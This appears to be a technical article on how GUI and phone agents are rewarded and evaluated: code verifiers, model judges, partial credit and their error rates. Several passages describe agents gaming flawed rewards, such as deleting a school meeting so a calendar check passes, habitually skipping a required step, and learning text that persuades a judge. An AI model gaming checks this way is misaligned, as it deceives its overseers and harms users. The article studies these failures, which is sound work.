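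Research on individual preferences, such as KnowU-Bench, has so far focused more on what the agent knows about its user than on the reward. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* describes software around Alibaba's agent that stores a profile of the user's preferences and records whether the user approved, changed, rejected or ignored each proposed task. These records affect what the agent proposes later and when. The reward in Alibaba's online training doesn't include the user's preferences or responses, since it comes from a program that checks the final state for each task. Alibaba lists better user profiles as future work.

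### When the app fails

Suppose a user asks an agent to add a particular kettle to their cart. The agent finds it, but the shop then shows a login page and the agent has no password. Rosset and colleagues give such an attempt two scores. The process score measures how well the agent worked under the circumstances, and the agent gets full marks if it reports the problem clearly. The outcome is scored as a failure because the kettle isn't in the cart. The agent doesn't lose process marks for captchas, missing logins or sold-out items, but it does for choosing the wrong product, inventing a claim or giving up after one try.

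A developer who trains on outcomes has to decide what to do with these blocked attempts. Suppose that three of eight attempts succeed, three choose the wrong kettle, and two find the right kettle but meet an expired login. The advantages are then:

| Treatment of blocked attempts | Success | Wrong kettle | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Count as successes | +0.77 | −1.29 | +0.77 |
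| Leave out | +1.00 | −1.00 | none |

Runs that end on a login page are hard to label, because counting them as failures discourages a correct search as much as a wrong choice, while counting them as successes rewards the agent for ending up there.

If logins expired at random, the first error would mostly average out over many groups. But when one app or route causes most of the blocks, training teaches the agent to avoid that app or route, even though it may work on customers' phones. Blocks also distort the success rates used to choose training tasks. If an agent completes a task 80% of the time when the app works, but the app is down for half the attempts, the measured success rate is 40%.

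Before Alibaba uses results from its physical phones, a vision-language model, which can read screenshots as well as text, reviews each whole attempt and labels it a success, a model failure or an environment failure. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* explains that confirmed environment failures go to the maintenance queue and to the scheduler, which stops sending tasks to unhealthy phones. Alibaba keeps validated attempts for training. In its benchmark, five judges vote on the label, and Alibaba leaves environment failures out of the success rate.

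Model failures are hard to tell apart from environment failures. When Alibaba compared the judge with human annotators, the judge labelled as model failures nine of the 29 attempts that the humans had labelled environment failures. Some failures may not clearly be one or the other. If an agent searches so fast that the shop shows a captcha, both the agent and the shop have contributed.

Leaving out environment failures also raises the reported score. In that comparison, human labellers marked 471 of 666 attempts as successful, or 70.7%. Without the 29 environment failures, the rate is 73.9%. This 3.2-point difference is almost as large as the 3.5-point lead that Alibaba's agent has over the runner-up on the company's own real-phone benchmark. Excluding environment failures gives a fairer measure of the model, but a score that includes them is closer to what users experience.

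### Binary or partial credit

Giving credit for partial progress can change which agent ranks higher. On OSWorld-v2, a benchmark of long desktop tasks, Alibaba's agent completes 13.9% of the tasks and scores 40.0% for partial progress, according to *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completes slightly fewer tasks, 13.0%, but scores 49.5% for partial progress. If a completed task counts as 100%, Alibaba's agent averages about 30% on the tasks it doesn't finish, and GPT-5.5 averages about 42%.

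Alibaba's online training still uses a binary reward of 1 or 0. The main argument for a binary reward is that a nearly finished task is often worth nothing to the user. Alibaba found that its own model repeatedly prepared everything correctly but stopped before the final tap that saves, sends or submits. Partial credit could give such an attempt most of the points.

The argument for partial credit is that it distinguishes between failures. Suppose all eight attempts at the Bilibili task fail, but four score 0.75 because they omit only the coin, and four score 0.25 because they only find the video. A binary reward gives no signal. Partial credit gives the better attempts an advantage of +1 and the others −1, so the agent learns to like and favourite the video.

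It may also learn to skip the coin. Suppose that in a later group one attempt succeeds:

| Result | Attempts | Advantage with partial credit | Advantage with binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sub-goals | 1 | +1.61 | +2.65 |
| Everything except the coin | 3 | +0.75 | −0.38 |
| Video found, nothing else | 4 | −0.96 | −0.38 |

Partial credit encourages the three attempts that omit the coin. This can stop as the agent improves, because the group's average eventually rises above 0.75. But it will continue if a reliable, incomplete routine scores higher on average than a riskier, complete one. For example, always skipping the coin scores 0.75 without ever doing what the user asked, while trying for all three actions averages 0.70 if it succeeds 60% of the time and scores 0.25 otherwise.

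Partial credit can be generous, as RealMobile's results show. On the 16 tasks that test refusals and impossible goals, the open-source model Step-GUI-8B succeeds on only one (6.2%) but has a progress score of 48.5%, presumably because it earns points for the steps it takes before it should have stopped.

A binary reward also fails to distinguish harmful failures from other failures. The attempt that stops after liking the video and the attempt that buys coins with the user's card both score 0, so training discourages them equally. RealMobile's partial scoring separates them by giving the first 0.5 and the second 0. A developer could also separate them without partial credit by giving vetoed attempts a negative score.

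### How often people agree

Rosset and colleagues measured how often two people give the same attempt the same label. The annotators first practised on ten attempts with known answers, then judged attempts by a small web agent. The comparison covers 103 tasks:

| Question | Agreement | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent achieve the user's goal? | 79.6% | 0.57 |
| Did the agent work well? | 72.8% | 0.45 |
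| Is the agent's rubric score at least 0.8? | 68.9% | 0.36 |

Cohen's κ corrects for agreement by chance. It is 0 when people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. For outcomes, chance alone would produce agreement on about 53% of the tasks. The annotators' κ was 0.57, which means their agreement was 57% of the way from that level to full agreement.

If every attempt had one correct label, and both annotators made mistakes independently and equally often, 79.6% agreement would mean that each was wrong about 12% of the time. Some disagreements do look like mistakes. When the researchers showed the annotators their automated judge's verdicts and reasoning, the annotators changed 34 outcome labels, 31 of them from success to failure. One annotator had accepted a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 because the agent set the right filters, but had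 overlooked a cheaper car in the results. The correct label for that attempt is failure, but in other cases the annotators may have changed their labels out of deference to the judge.

Even after seeing the same reasoning, the annotators agreed on only 82.5% of outcomes, and their agreement on process stayed at 72.8%. The remaining disagreements are probably more often about standards, such as how much a missing detail matters. A majority vote still produces a label for these attempts, but the label doesn't show how divided the annotators were. A developer could instead assign a reward of 0.5 to an attempt that half of the annotators accept, or leave it out of training. Stricter instructions would make the annotators agree more often, but users would still have different standards, and none of these annotators had made the request themselves.

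Agreement within one team also doesn't guarantee that another team would apply the same standard. The annotators of AgentRewardBench, an earlier collection of attempts at web tasks, agreed 89.3% of the time. Rosset and colleagues had an expert re-examine 30 attempts that those annotators had labelled successful, and the expert rejected eight.

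## Checking outcomes with code

A code verifier is a program that checks the result of an attempt by inspecting the files, databases or settings where the app stores it on the phone. It can therefore detect things that no screenshot shows. It also gives the same verdict every time it checks the same attempt, whereas two annotators can disagree. However, if the programmer overlooked a case, the verifier misjudges that case in every attempt.

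### Moving a dentist appointment

Suppose a user asks the agent to move Thursday's dentist appointment to 3 pm. A simple verifier might look like this:

```
reset the phone to the saved state "family calendar"
    # Thu 12 Nov: Dentist 14:00-14:30
    #             School meeting 15:00-16:00

run the agent: "Move Thursday's dentist appointment to 3 pm"

events = all rows in the calendar database
new = rows where title = "Dentist" and start = 12 Nov 15:00
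old = rows where title = "Dentist" and start = 12 Nov 14:00

if count(new) = 1 and count(old) = 0: reward = 1
otherwise: reward = 0
```

The reset gives every attempt the same starting point. Without it, an agent could get credit for work that an earlier attempt left behind. *Surfer 2* (2025) describes this problem in WebArena, a set of self-hosted websites for testing web agents. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) reports six successes on the related benchmark VisualWebArena that came from changes that had accumulated on the sites.

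This verifier can produce a false negative, which means it rejects a good result. If the agent deletes the old entry and creates a new one called "Dentist appointment" at 3 pm, the user has what they wanted, but the reward is 0 because the title doesn't match.

The verifier can also produce a false positive, where it accepts a bad result. The school meeting starts at 3 pm too, so an agent might delete it to make room for the dentist entry. That entry is then in the slot the verifier checks, and the reward is 1.

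Both errors affect training. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, but the verifier rejects one because it uses the longer title. The accepted attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, while the other correct attempt gets −0.38, the same as the six failures. If no attempt is correct and the verifier accepts the one that deleted the meeting, that attempt gets +2.65, so the largest update in the group reinforces deleting the meeting.

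The developer can fix the false positive by saving a copy of the calendar before the attempt and requiring every other entry to stay the same. But the comparison has to ignore fields that the app updates by itself, such as the time of the last sync, or it will reject good attempts. It also covers only the calendar, so it won't detect whether the agent texts the school to cancel the meeting.

### Ten thousand verifiers written by agents

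Writing such checks by hand takes too long for a large task pool, so Alibaba automates it. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* describes coding agents that first study the source code of the apps in the simulated phone and write reusable routines for loading data into them. These routines fill phones such as the PhD student's. Once the tasks for a phone exist, a coding agent starts the phone, loads the data and writes a verifier for each task.

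Alibaba tests a verifier by having several different models attempt the task. A model judge then reads the record of each attempt and assesses whether the verifier's verdicts fit what happened. The verifiers for all of the roughly 10,000 tasks in Alibaba's pool went through this test.

The cross-check would probably catch the title problem in the dentist example, because the judge would see a correct calendar where the verifier reported a failure. The deleted meeting is harder to catch, because if the judge didn't notice the deletion, it would agree with the verifier's wrong verdict. The test also covers only results that the chosen models produced, and the agent may produce others during training. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* gives no error rate for the finished verifiers in its description of this process.

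Alibaba finds verifiers slow to write and validate, even with stronger models, so it reserves them for online reinforcement learning. It selects demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning with a model judge that picks out useful steps. Training on these steps worked at least as well as training on complete trajectories that verifiers had accepted.

### What audits found

Most of the evidence on how often code verifiers are wrong comes from public benchmarks, because outsiders can rerun or review them. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures. It separated valid attempts that the verifier had rejected from attempts at broken tasks, which nobody could have completed.

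| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Valid result rejected | Broken task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop) | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena (business software) | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench (live web) | 23 | 0 | 5 |
| All | 150 | 16 (10.7%) | 7 (4.7%) |

Overall, 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval: 10.4% to 22.0%). One OSWorld task required the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery. In WebArena, an agent correctly listed the five posts recommending a single book, but the verifier rejected the answer.

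WorkArena did best, probably because its verifiers check particular records and fields in one company's software, where the right value is usually clear. But the samples are small. If 10% of a verifier's fail verdicts were wrong, a review of 24 of them would still find no errors about 8% of the time. The overall share of verdicts judged wrong also depends on the reviewer, and ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% on 104 attempts that two human groups and two models all labelled.

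In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) audited a larger set of OSWorld attempts, on 361 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, the corrected version of the benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the verifiers' checks on 55.9% of the tasks. Two annotators agreed that 34 of the rejected attempts (about 21%) were successful. Counting them raises the success rate to about 65%.

Several of these errors resemble the dentist example. In one task, the agent had to name a file based on the mountain in a photo. The verifier accepted "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg" but not the agent's "Mount Huashan.jpg". In another, the agent had to add a column to a table that already had columns A and B, and the task didn't specify where. The agent used column D, but the verifier checked only column C. In a third, the agent changed Chrome's language to Korean with shell commands, but the verifier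 was written for changes made through the menus. Alibaba works around one version of this problem by recording the agent's commands in the terminal's history, where verifiers may look for them.

Faulty verifiers also make model judges look less accurate than they are. Cui and colleagues' judging system agreed with OSWorld's verifiers on 83.1% of the Claude attempts, but with the human-corrected labels on 92.9%.

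Successes that the verifier wrongly rejected are fairly easy to correct if someone reviews the failures. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) keeps the original score and changes a failure to a success only when evidence shows that the agent met every requirement. Reviewers check the state of the website first and then screenshots, and they don't accept the agent's claims as proof. But reviewing only failures can only raise the score, because it leaves out attempts that the verifier wrongly accepted.

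The evidence on wrongly accepted attempts is mixed. Cui and colleagues reviewed every Claude attempt that OSWorld's verifiers had accepted and found no false positives. *Surfer 2* tightened WebArena's text matching because 176 of its tasks accept any answer that contains the required words, even if the rest is wrong.

*Veritas* (2026) tests the official verifiers of six agent benchmarks by running them on results deliberately constructed to be right or wrong. Most of the benchmarks are for agents that don't work through a GUI. In Agents' Last Exam, 27 of the 82 audited tasks had a verifier that accepted a wrong result or rejected a correct one. In τ²-bench, which tests agents that use tools to serve customers, the verifiers for 33 of 146 tasks accepted an attempt that was close but wrong, although they rejected one that did nothing. Across the six benchmarks, the verifiers were too lenient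 more often than too strict.

These findings are compatible because Cui and colleagues counted errors in what one agent did, while *Veritas* counts tasks for which some wrong result would pass. A verifier can have such a flaw for years without any agent encountering it. A low false-positive rate on a benchmark is therefore weaker evidence of the verifier's reliability in training, where the agent makes many more attempts and the reward reinforces whatever passes.

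### Why this doesn't work in Taobao

Alibaba can generate verifiers because it runs the simulated phone's apps and their servers itself. Its agents can read the source code, put an order in the database and look up the result. The simulated phone is based on a system with 20 apps, far fewer than Alibaba's physical phones cover.

A shopping app keeps the cart on the shop's server, which the company training the agent usually can't query. The company can't fully reset the app either, because restoring the phone to an earlier state doesn't remove an item from the cart or unsend a message. Each attempt can therefore change the starting point for the next one, and the company has to clean up through the app itself.

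Switching to a simulated phone often fails too, because many commercial apps detect emulators, as *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* explains. On physical phones, mistakes can cost real money, and a new app version can rename a button or move it to another page overnight, so a check that used to work may fail a correct attempt.

### Checking the screens instead of the database

For RealMobile, Xiaomi wrote code that checks the record of an attempt, which includes the screenshots, the actions and each screen's interface tree. The interface tree is Android's structured description of the screen, with the text, identifier and position of each element. Rules written in XPath, a language for searching such trees, look for the elements that a sub-goal requires.

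One rule checks whether the agent added a product to the cart. It looks for an element labelled "add to cart" and tests whether the agent's tap landed inside it. This shows that the agent tapped the right button, but not that the item reached the cart. The agent might still have had to choose a size, or the item might have sold out. A stricter rule would open the cart afterwards and look for the product there.

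Another rule checks a search for tomorrow's trains from Beijing to Shanghai in the travel app Ctrip. It requires Beijing in the departure field, Shanghai in the arrival field and the word "Tomorrow" somewhere on the page. If the agent chose the wrong date but a hotel advert on the page contained "Tomorrow", the attempt would pass. A correct search would fail if a new version of the app showed the date as "12 Nov".

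The interface tree also omits some text, especially text inside images. Xiaomi's program therefore first runs optical character recognition (OCR) on every screenshot so that the rules can search the visible text. It then checks the veto conditions and, if none applies, the sub-goals.

Some requirements involve several screens, so Xiaomi writes extra code for them. In one task, the agent has to find the earliest suitable train and then look up the taxi time to its station in Amap, a navigation app. The code checks that the agent identified the train before it looked up the taxi time. This catches an agent that guesses the station. But it could also reject an agent that first looked up the taxi times to all of Beijing's main stations and then used the right one.

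Code can also check whether information stays the same between apps. For the rainy-day playlist, *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* compares the song titles that the agent typed into QQ Music's search box with the titles that OCR found on Xiaohongshu. This comparison would not detect an error if the agent typed the right title but chose a cover by another singer.

These rules are reproducible, and a developer can read them to find out why an attempt failed. But they check what appeared on the screen, so they lack the main advantage of a database check. Someone also has to write them for each task and update them when the app changes, which is manageable for RealMobile's 100 tasks but much harder for a training pool with thousands of tasks.

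### The last tap before payment

RealMobile ends payment tasks at the final confirmation page to avoid real purchases. The scorer can still check whether the agent found the right product, address and price, but not whether it would ask the user for approval before tapping "Pay".

The test also misses problems that arise during payment. The bank may decline the card, or the app may ask for a fingerprint. If the connection drops after the agent taps "Pay", the agent has to check whether the order went through before it tries again, or the user may pay twice. A high RealMobile score is not evidence that the agent handles any of these problems well. A developer could test for some of them with a simulated shop and fake money, but only the ones that the simulation includes.

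### When there are too many tasks to check

In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 20,000 tasks on Ubuntu and Windows computers, where programs can inspect files and settings directly. They still considered the tasks too diverse to write a state check for each one, so they used a model judge to sort attempts into successes and failures when building training data.

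To choose a judge, they drew 500 tasks at random, had the model Qwen3-VL-Plus attempt them, and compared the verdicts of two existing judging methods with those of human experts. They measured agreement and the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted attempts that succeeded with the share of successful attempts that the judge accepted. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures rather than reported in it, assuming that each task had one attempt and that F1 refers to successes.

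| Judge | Agreement | F1 | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGUI | 76.60% | 66.48% | 98–117 | 0–19 |
| WebJudge | 90.00% | 77.27% | 0–19 | 31–50 |

The derivation uses F1 = 2*T*/(2*T* + *E*), where *T* is the number of real successes that the judge accepted and *E* is its number of errors. WebJudge disagreed with the experts on 50 of 500 attempts, so an F1 of 77.27% means that *T* is 85. For ZeroGUI, *E* is 117 and *T* is 116. There were therefore at least 116 real successes, and WebJudge rejected at least 31 of them. It made only 50 errors in total, so it accepted at most 19 failures. (The paper's text gives WebJudge's F1 as 77.42%, but no whole number of successes produces that value with 50 errors.)

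About half of the attempts that ZeroGUI accepted were failures, compared with at most 18% of those that WebJudge accepted. Bu and colleagues chose WebJudge because it agreed more closely with the experts, which they attribute to its splitting the evaluation into three stages. The experts were double-checking the judges' verdicts, and might have agreed with them less often if they had labelled the attempts without seeing those verdicts.

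The study did not measure state checks, so it doesn't show that a model judge is more accurate than code. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compares the two against expert labels of agents' attempts at web tasks. The benchmarks' own rules consistently underestimated the agents' success rates, while a judge based on GPT-4o usually overestimated them. On WebArena, the rules also ranked the agent based on Qwen2.5-VL above the one based on GPT-4o, while the experts ranked the GPT-4o agent higher.

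*An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), which introduced WebJudge, used the same collection of 1,302 attempts. The rules' success rates differed from the experts' by 9.8 percentage points on average, while those of WebJudge with GPT-4o were closer, differing by 5.9 points. However, a judge that wrongly accepts as many failures as it wrongly rejects successes will get the success rate exactly right, even though each of those attempts receives the wrong reward. The expert labels may also be too generous, as Rosset and colleagues suggested in their re-examination. If so, the rules underestimate success by less than these figures imply.

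## Judging outcomes with models

An outcome reward model takes a user's instruction and the record of an attempt, and estimates whether the attempt succeeded. Xiong and colleagues write it as

$$\hat{r} = \mathcal{M}(I, \tau) \in \{0, 1\}$$

where *I* is the instruction, *τ* is the trajectory and *r̂* is the estimated reward. For the Taobao task, *τ* holds the screenshots and taps, and *r̂* = 1 means that the model judge considers the item to be in the cart. Most judges are general vision-language models with a suitable prompt, though some developers train one for the purpose. Either kind works in apps whose servers the developer can't query, and nobody has to write new code for each task.

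A judge's false positive rate is the share of failed attempts that it accepts, and its recall is the share of successful attempts that it accepts. Agreement with humans counts both kinds of error together, so judges with the same agreement can have different false positive rates. Xiaomi compared a judge with human spot-checks on 320 attempts and found 94% agreement, or about 19 disagreements (*Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report*). If 256 of those attempts had succeeded and 64 had failed, the judge's false positive rate could be anywhere from 0%, if all 19 errors were rejected successes, to 30%, if all 19 were accepted failures.

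### Which screenshots the judge receives

A fifty-step attempt leaves about fifty screenshots, and the decisive mistake may be visible in only one of them. Giving the judge only the last few takes the least compute. Xiong and colleagues tested this with the ZeroGUI judge on OGRBench, a collection of 1,409 attempts on phones, computers and websites, and averaged the results over eight underlying models. Increasing the number of screenshots from the last two to the last ten helped the judge find evidence of success, raising the share of successes it recognised from 70.7% to 84.9%. Precision, the share of accepted attempts that had succeeded, was 84.9% in both cases, so about one accepted attempt in seven was still a failure.

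The judge that comes with WebVoyager, a benchmark of web tasks, reads up to 30 screenshots at once. Rosset and colleagues argue that the judge must then find a few relevant details among many irrelevant ones. Their own system, the Universal Verifier, first writes a rubric and rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion, then examines the most relevant screenshots for each criterion separately. In one task, the agent had to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon. If screenshots were ranked only once for the whole task, magazine pages could fill the top places. Ranking them for each criterion keeps the Amazon product page among the screenshots examined. The method needs many model calls, about 65 for an attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria, though many of them can run at the same time.

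Xiaomi's judge instead splits the request into sub-tasks. "Search for an item on Taobao and add it to the cart" becomes four: opening Taobao, searching, selecting the item and adding it. At each step, the judge decides which sub-task the agent is working on and whether it is now complete, and Xiaomi keeps the attempt only if all four are completed. Xiaomi found whole-attempt verdicts unreliable on long tasks, where a judge may average over the parts and accept an attempt that completes only three of the four. However, requiring every sub-task means that the judge wrongly rejects more correct attempts as the number of sub-tasks grows. If it recognises each completed sub-task 98% of the time, independently of the others, it accepts 92% of correct attempts with four sub-tasks but only 82% of those with ten.

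In *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat an agent's attempt at a task as a video with one frame per action. To fit high-resolution frames into the model, they discard large uniform areas within each frame and patches that have hardly changed since an earlier frame. This leaves mostly the text and buttons that the agent's actions affected. Their judge has only 8 billion parameters, but on their own benchmark it reached 84.7% accuracy and 87.7% recall, compared with 75.0% and 66.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

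Public collections contain mostly successful demonstrations, so Song and colleagues created failed examples for this judge's training data by having GPT-5.2 write a different instruction for a successful recording. The new instruction makes sense on the same screens, but the recording doesn't fulfil it. These pairs teach the judge to compare the instruction with the screen, but an agent's real failures are often subtler because the agent was at least trying to do the right task. The data also includes about 23,000 real attempts by 30 agents at OSWorld tasks. Their labels come from OSWorld's code verifiers, which reject some good results, so a judge trained on those labels may learn to reject them too.

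### The agent's reasoning and final answer

An agent also produces text, including its reasoning, its list of actions and its closing message to the user, and this text can mislead a judge. In one of Rosset and colleagues' examples, an agent asked to report notable performance comparisons for an image-captioning model opened the right paper but reported an improvement of 6.2%, when the abstract gives 2.8%. An agent in training may even learn to write text that persuades its judge.

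Judges deal with this in different ways. WebJudge receives the agent's actions but not its final answer. The Universal Verifier receives both, but it scores the rubric once from the text alone and again with the screenshots. If the two scores differ, the agent may have invented something, and the screenshots take precedence.

Leaving the agent's final answer out of the judge's input is risky when the answer is what the user asked for. One agent, asked to list neighbourhood maps of Brooklyn, reached the correct transit authority page and extracted the names but never gave the user the list. A human annotator nearly gave it credit, and a judge that couldn't see the final answer probably would.

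Song and colleagues leave out the text entirely, including the actions, so the same judge can score any agent and no agent can sway it by describing its own work. The judge then has to infer each tap from the change between two screenshots, and it can infer wrongly. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models by the Youtu-Agent Team, describes an attempt in which the agent clicked "OK" in a dialog box, but a judge inferred that it had never confirmed the dialog and rejected the attempt. Marking the position of each click on the screenshot prevents many such errors.

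### Rubrics for a family of tasks

The Universal Verifier writes a new rubric for each request. Xiong and colleagues reuse most of theirs. A model first assigns the request to one of eight families, such as deleting something, sending a message or moving a file. Each family has a fixed rubric with verification steps, common pitfalls and special rules. The rubric for deletions, for example, covers whether the agent removed the right thing, all of it and nothing more. The model then adds at most two checks for the particular request. Each check must rest on an explicit phrase or value in the request, and the model may add none. With *R* for the combined rubric and *τ′* for the selected screenshots, the judge becomes

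$$\hat{r} = f(I, \tau', R)$$

Both parts of the rubric improve accuracy. With Qwen3.5-122B as the judge, accuracy on OGRBench was 81.5% without any rubric, 84.9% with only the family rubric, 85.2% with only the request's own checks and 86.9% with both. The choice of judge model makes a larger difference. The same rubric method reached 84.0% with the weakest of eight models and 90.8% with the best, Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

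The comparison with other judges needs some caution because Xiong and colleagues developed the family rubrics on attempts at two sets of phone tasks, AndroidWorld and MobileWorld, and the phone tasks in OGRBench also come from AndroidWorld. Averaged over the eight models, their method beat ZeroGUI by 4.6 points of F1 on phones, but by at most 0.6 points on the three desktop systems. Familiarity with the phone tasks may explain part of that difference, but it can't explain all of it, because the method also gained 4.2 points on websites.

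It is also unclear how much a slightly better judge improves the agent. Xiong and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter agent on MobileWorld with four different judges. The agent's success rate rose from 19.7% to 23.9% with their judge, 23.1% with one called DigiRL, and 22.2% with each of the other two. If the test consisted of MobileWorld's 117 tasks, the differences between judges amount to one or two tasks. In a separate test on AndroidWorld attempts, DigiRL accepted 22.7% of failures as successes, about twice as many as Xiong and colleagues' judge, yet the agent trained with DigiRL was nearly as good.

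Rosset and colleagues add two rules for requests with several parts. The first is that the verifier should drop a criterion when its condition isn't met. If the user wants organic blueberries, or ordinary ones when the organic ones are sold out, the verifier scores only the criterion that applies. The second is that it shouldn't deduct points twice for the same mistake. One agent had to find which member of NSYNC or the Backstreet Boys has the longest last name and report his net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, then looked up Timberlake's net worth correctly. It lost points for choosing the wrong singer but not for reporting that singer's net worth.

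### Letting the judge look for itself

Screenshots sometimes don't show whether the agent completed the task. *CUARewardBench* includes an attempt to compress an image to under 600 KB in the image editor GIMP. The agent succeeded, but the judge couldn't confirm it because no screenshot showed the new file's size.

A judge that can act could open the file's properties. In *ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), one model decides what evidence is missing, and other agents collect it from the device. In the best cases, this raised accuracy by 5.3% and F1 by 19.4%. The judging system by Cui and colleagues also interacts with the computer.

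For shopping apps, opening the cart after the attempt is probably the closest a developer can get to a database check. But this takes extra time on a physical phone, and it has to happen before the next attempt changes the account. Checking can also change the app's state, for example when opening a chat marks a message as read.

Giving a judge more evidence won't fix every error. *CUARewardBench* classifies 53 mistakes made by its best single judge. Only the GIMP case was caused by information missing from the screenshots, though such cases are probably more common in shopping apps. In 19 cases the judge had the right facts but reasoned badly, as when it confirmed that the agent had set the decimal separator to a comma and then reversed that conclusion. In 16 it misread the screen, and in nine it misread an action. In the other eight it lacked knowledge of the software, such as the fact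 that Ubuntu has separate settings for text size and screen magnification. In that case, the user wanted larger text and the agent magnified the whole screen.

### False positives in older and newer judges

Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier with two earlier judges on two sets of web task attempts by the same small agent. Their own experts labelled the 140 attempts in the first set, and outside annotators labelled the 106 in the second.

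| Judge | Underlying model | Failures accepted, first set | Successes recognised, first set | Failures accepted, second set | Successes recognised, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 76% | 60% | 88% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 56% | 28% | 82% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 67% | 40% | 88% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 43% | 26% | 71% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 68% | 8% | 69% |

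Giving the two older judges a stronger model made them accept fewer failures but reject more successes. The Universal Verifier did better than both when all three used the same model, so its design accounts for much of the improvement.

The 8% is the better guide to new tasks. Rosset and colleagues spent three weeks improving the verifier against the first set, so the 1% may partly reflect tuning to those 140 attempts. Agreement with the human labels also varied between runs with identical prompts (Cohen's κ ranged from 0.64 to 0.71) because the model wrote a somewhat different rubric each time.

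A judge's results on one set of tasks may be a poor guide to its results on another. WebVoyager's judge originally agreed with humans on 85.3% of 300 tasks, with a κ of 0.70, but its κ was 0.31 and 0.13 on Rosset and colleagues' two sets. The Universal Verifier's recall must also vary between sets. It accepted 71.0% of GPT-5's attempts at the WebVoyager tasks, which would be impossible if it accepted only 69% of successes and a smaller share of failures.

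The verifier's separate process score is more generous because it credits good work even when something outside the agent's control blocked it. On WebTailBench, another set of web tasks, 63.5% of GPT-5's attempts had a good process score but only 39.9% had a successful outcome. A developer who trained on the process score alone would therefore reward the agent in at least 23.6% of all attempts even though the user didn't get what they wanted. The process score is also less reliable. On the second set, the verifier gave a good process score to 20% of the attempts whose process the annotators had marked as poor. The process score is more useful for diagnosis, such as distinguishing an agent that can't search from one that keeps meeting login pages.

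### What the benchmarks for judges measure

*CUARewardBench* contains 272 attempts by seven agents at OSWorld's desktop tasks. Human annotators labelled 139 of them successes and 133 failures. They counted attempts with harmful side effects as failures, but did not penalise harmless extra clicks. The best single judge, the open-source model GLM-4.5V, had a precision of 82.9%. It accepted 77.0% of the successes and 16.5% of the failures. All the judges tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

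Models trained to operate computers weren't necessarily better judges. GUI-Owl-32B, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-32B trained on GUI tasks, did worse as a judge than the original. It wrote shorter reasoning, and the Youtu-Agent Team suspects that the specialised training weakened its ability to reason. A judge trained only on attempts at 43 tasks in Chrome recognised 20.1% of the successes across OSWorld's applications.

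The wording of the prompt also affects the balance between rejecting successes and accepting failures. With ZeroGUI's prompt, which only has the model judge whether the task succeeded, GLM-4.5V recognised 92.8% of the successes but accepted 29.3% of the failures. The stricter prompt used for the results above also has the model identify redundant steps and the first error.

The Youtu-Agent Team then combined three judges and used a verdict only when all three agreed. Precision rose to 89.8%, but the reported rates imply that the judges reached no joint verdict on 94 of the 272 attempts and that all three accepted the same nine failures. If their errors had been independent, one would expect all three to accept only about one (0.180 × 0.165 × 0.293 × 133 ≈ 1.2). Two of the judges were the same model with different prompts, which may be part of the reason. Adding judges therefore helps much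 less than multiplying their error rates would suggest.

*AgentRewardBench* covers web tasks. Its main finding, as Rosset and colleagues summarise it, is that none of the judges, which used models such as GPT-4o, exceeded 70% precision. The human labels used to score the judges are also in doubt. In a sample of 30 attempts, Rosset and colleagues' expert rejected eight that had been labelled successes. In one of these, the task was to open the listing whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent opened a listing with a screenshot from a phone. The expert's rejections amount to 27% of the sample, but with so few attempts the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 44%. If many labelled successes are really failures, judges are scored as correct for accepting them, which makes lenient judges look better than they are and strict ones look worse.

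*CUARewardBench* excludes tasks that no agent completed and tasks that nearly all agents completed. This makes the test more informative about judges in general, but it leaves out the hardest tasks, where false positives do the most damage.

### When most attempts fail

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts and 20% succeed. A judge that recognises 90% of successes and accepts 10% of failures will reward 180 of the 200 successes and 80 of the 800 failures, so 69% of the 260 rewarded attempts are real successes. If the judge accepts only 2% of failures, it rewards 16 of them, and 92% of rewarded attempts are real successes.

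In general, with true success rate *p*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

With recall at 90%, the share of rewarded attempts that really succeeded is:

| True success rate | 10% of failures accepted | 2% of failures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95% | 99% |
| 50% | 90% | 98% |
| 20% | 69% | 92% |
| 5% | 32% | 70% |
| 1% | 8% | 31% |

The judge's precision is lowest on hard tasks because there are few successes to reward and many failures to accept by mistake. This can happen even when the judge is equally good in every row. Its precision on a balanced benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its precision on tasks that the agent is only starting to learn.

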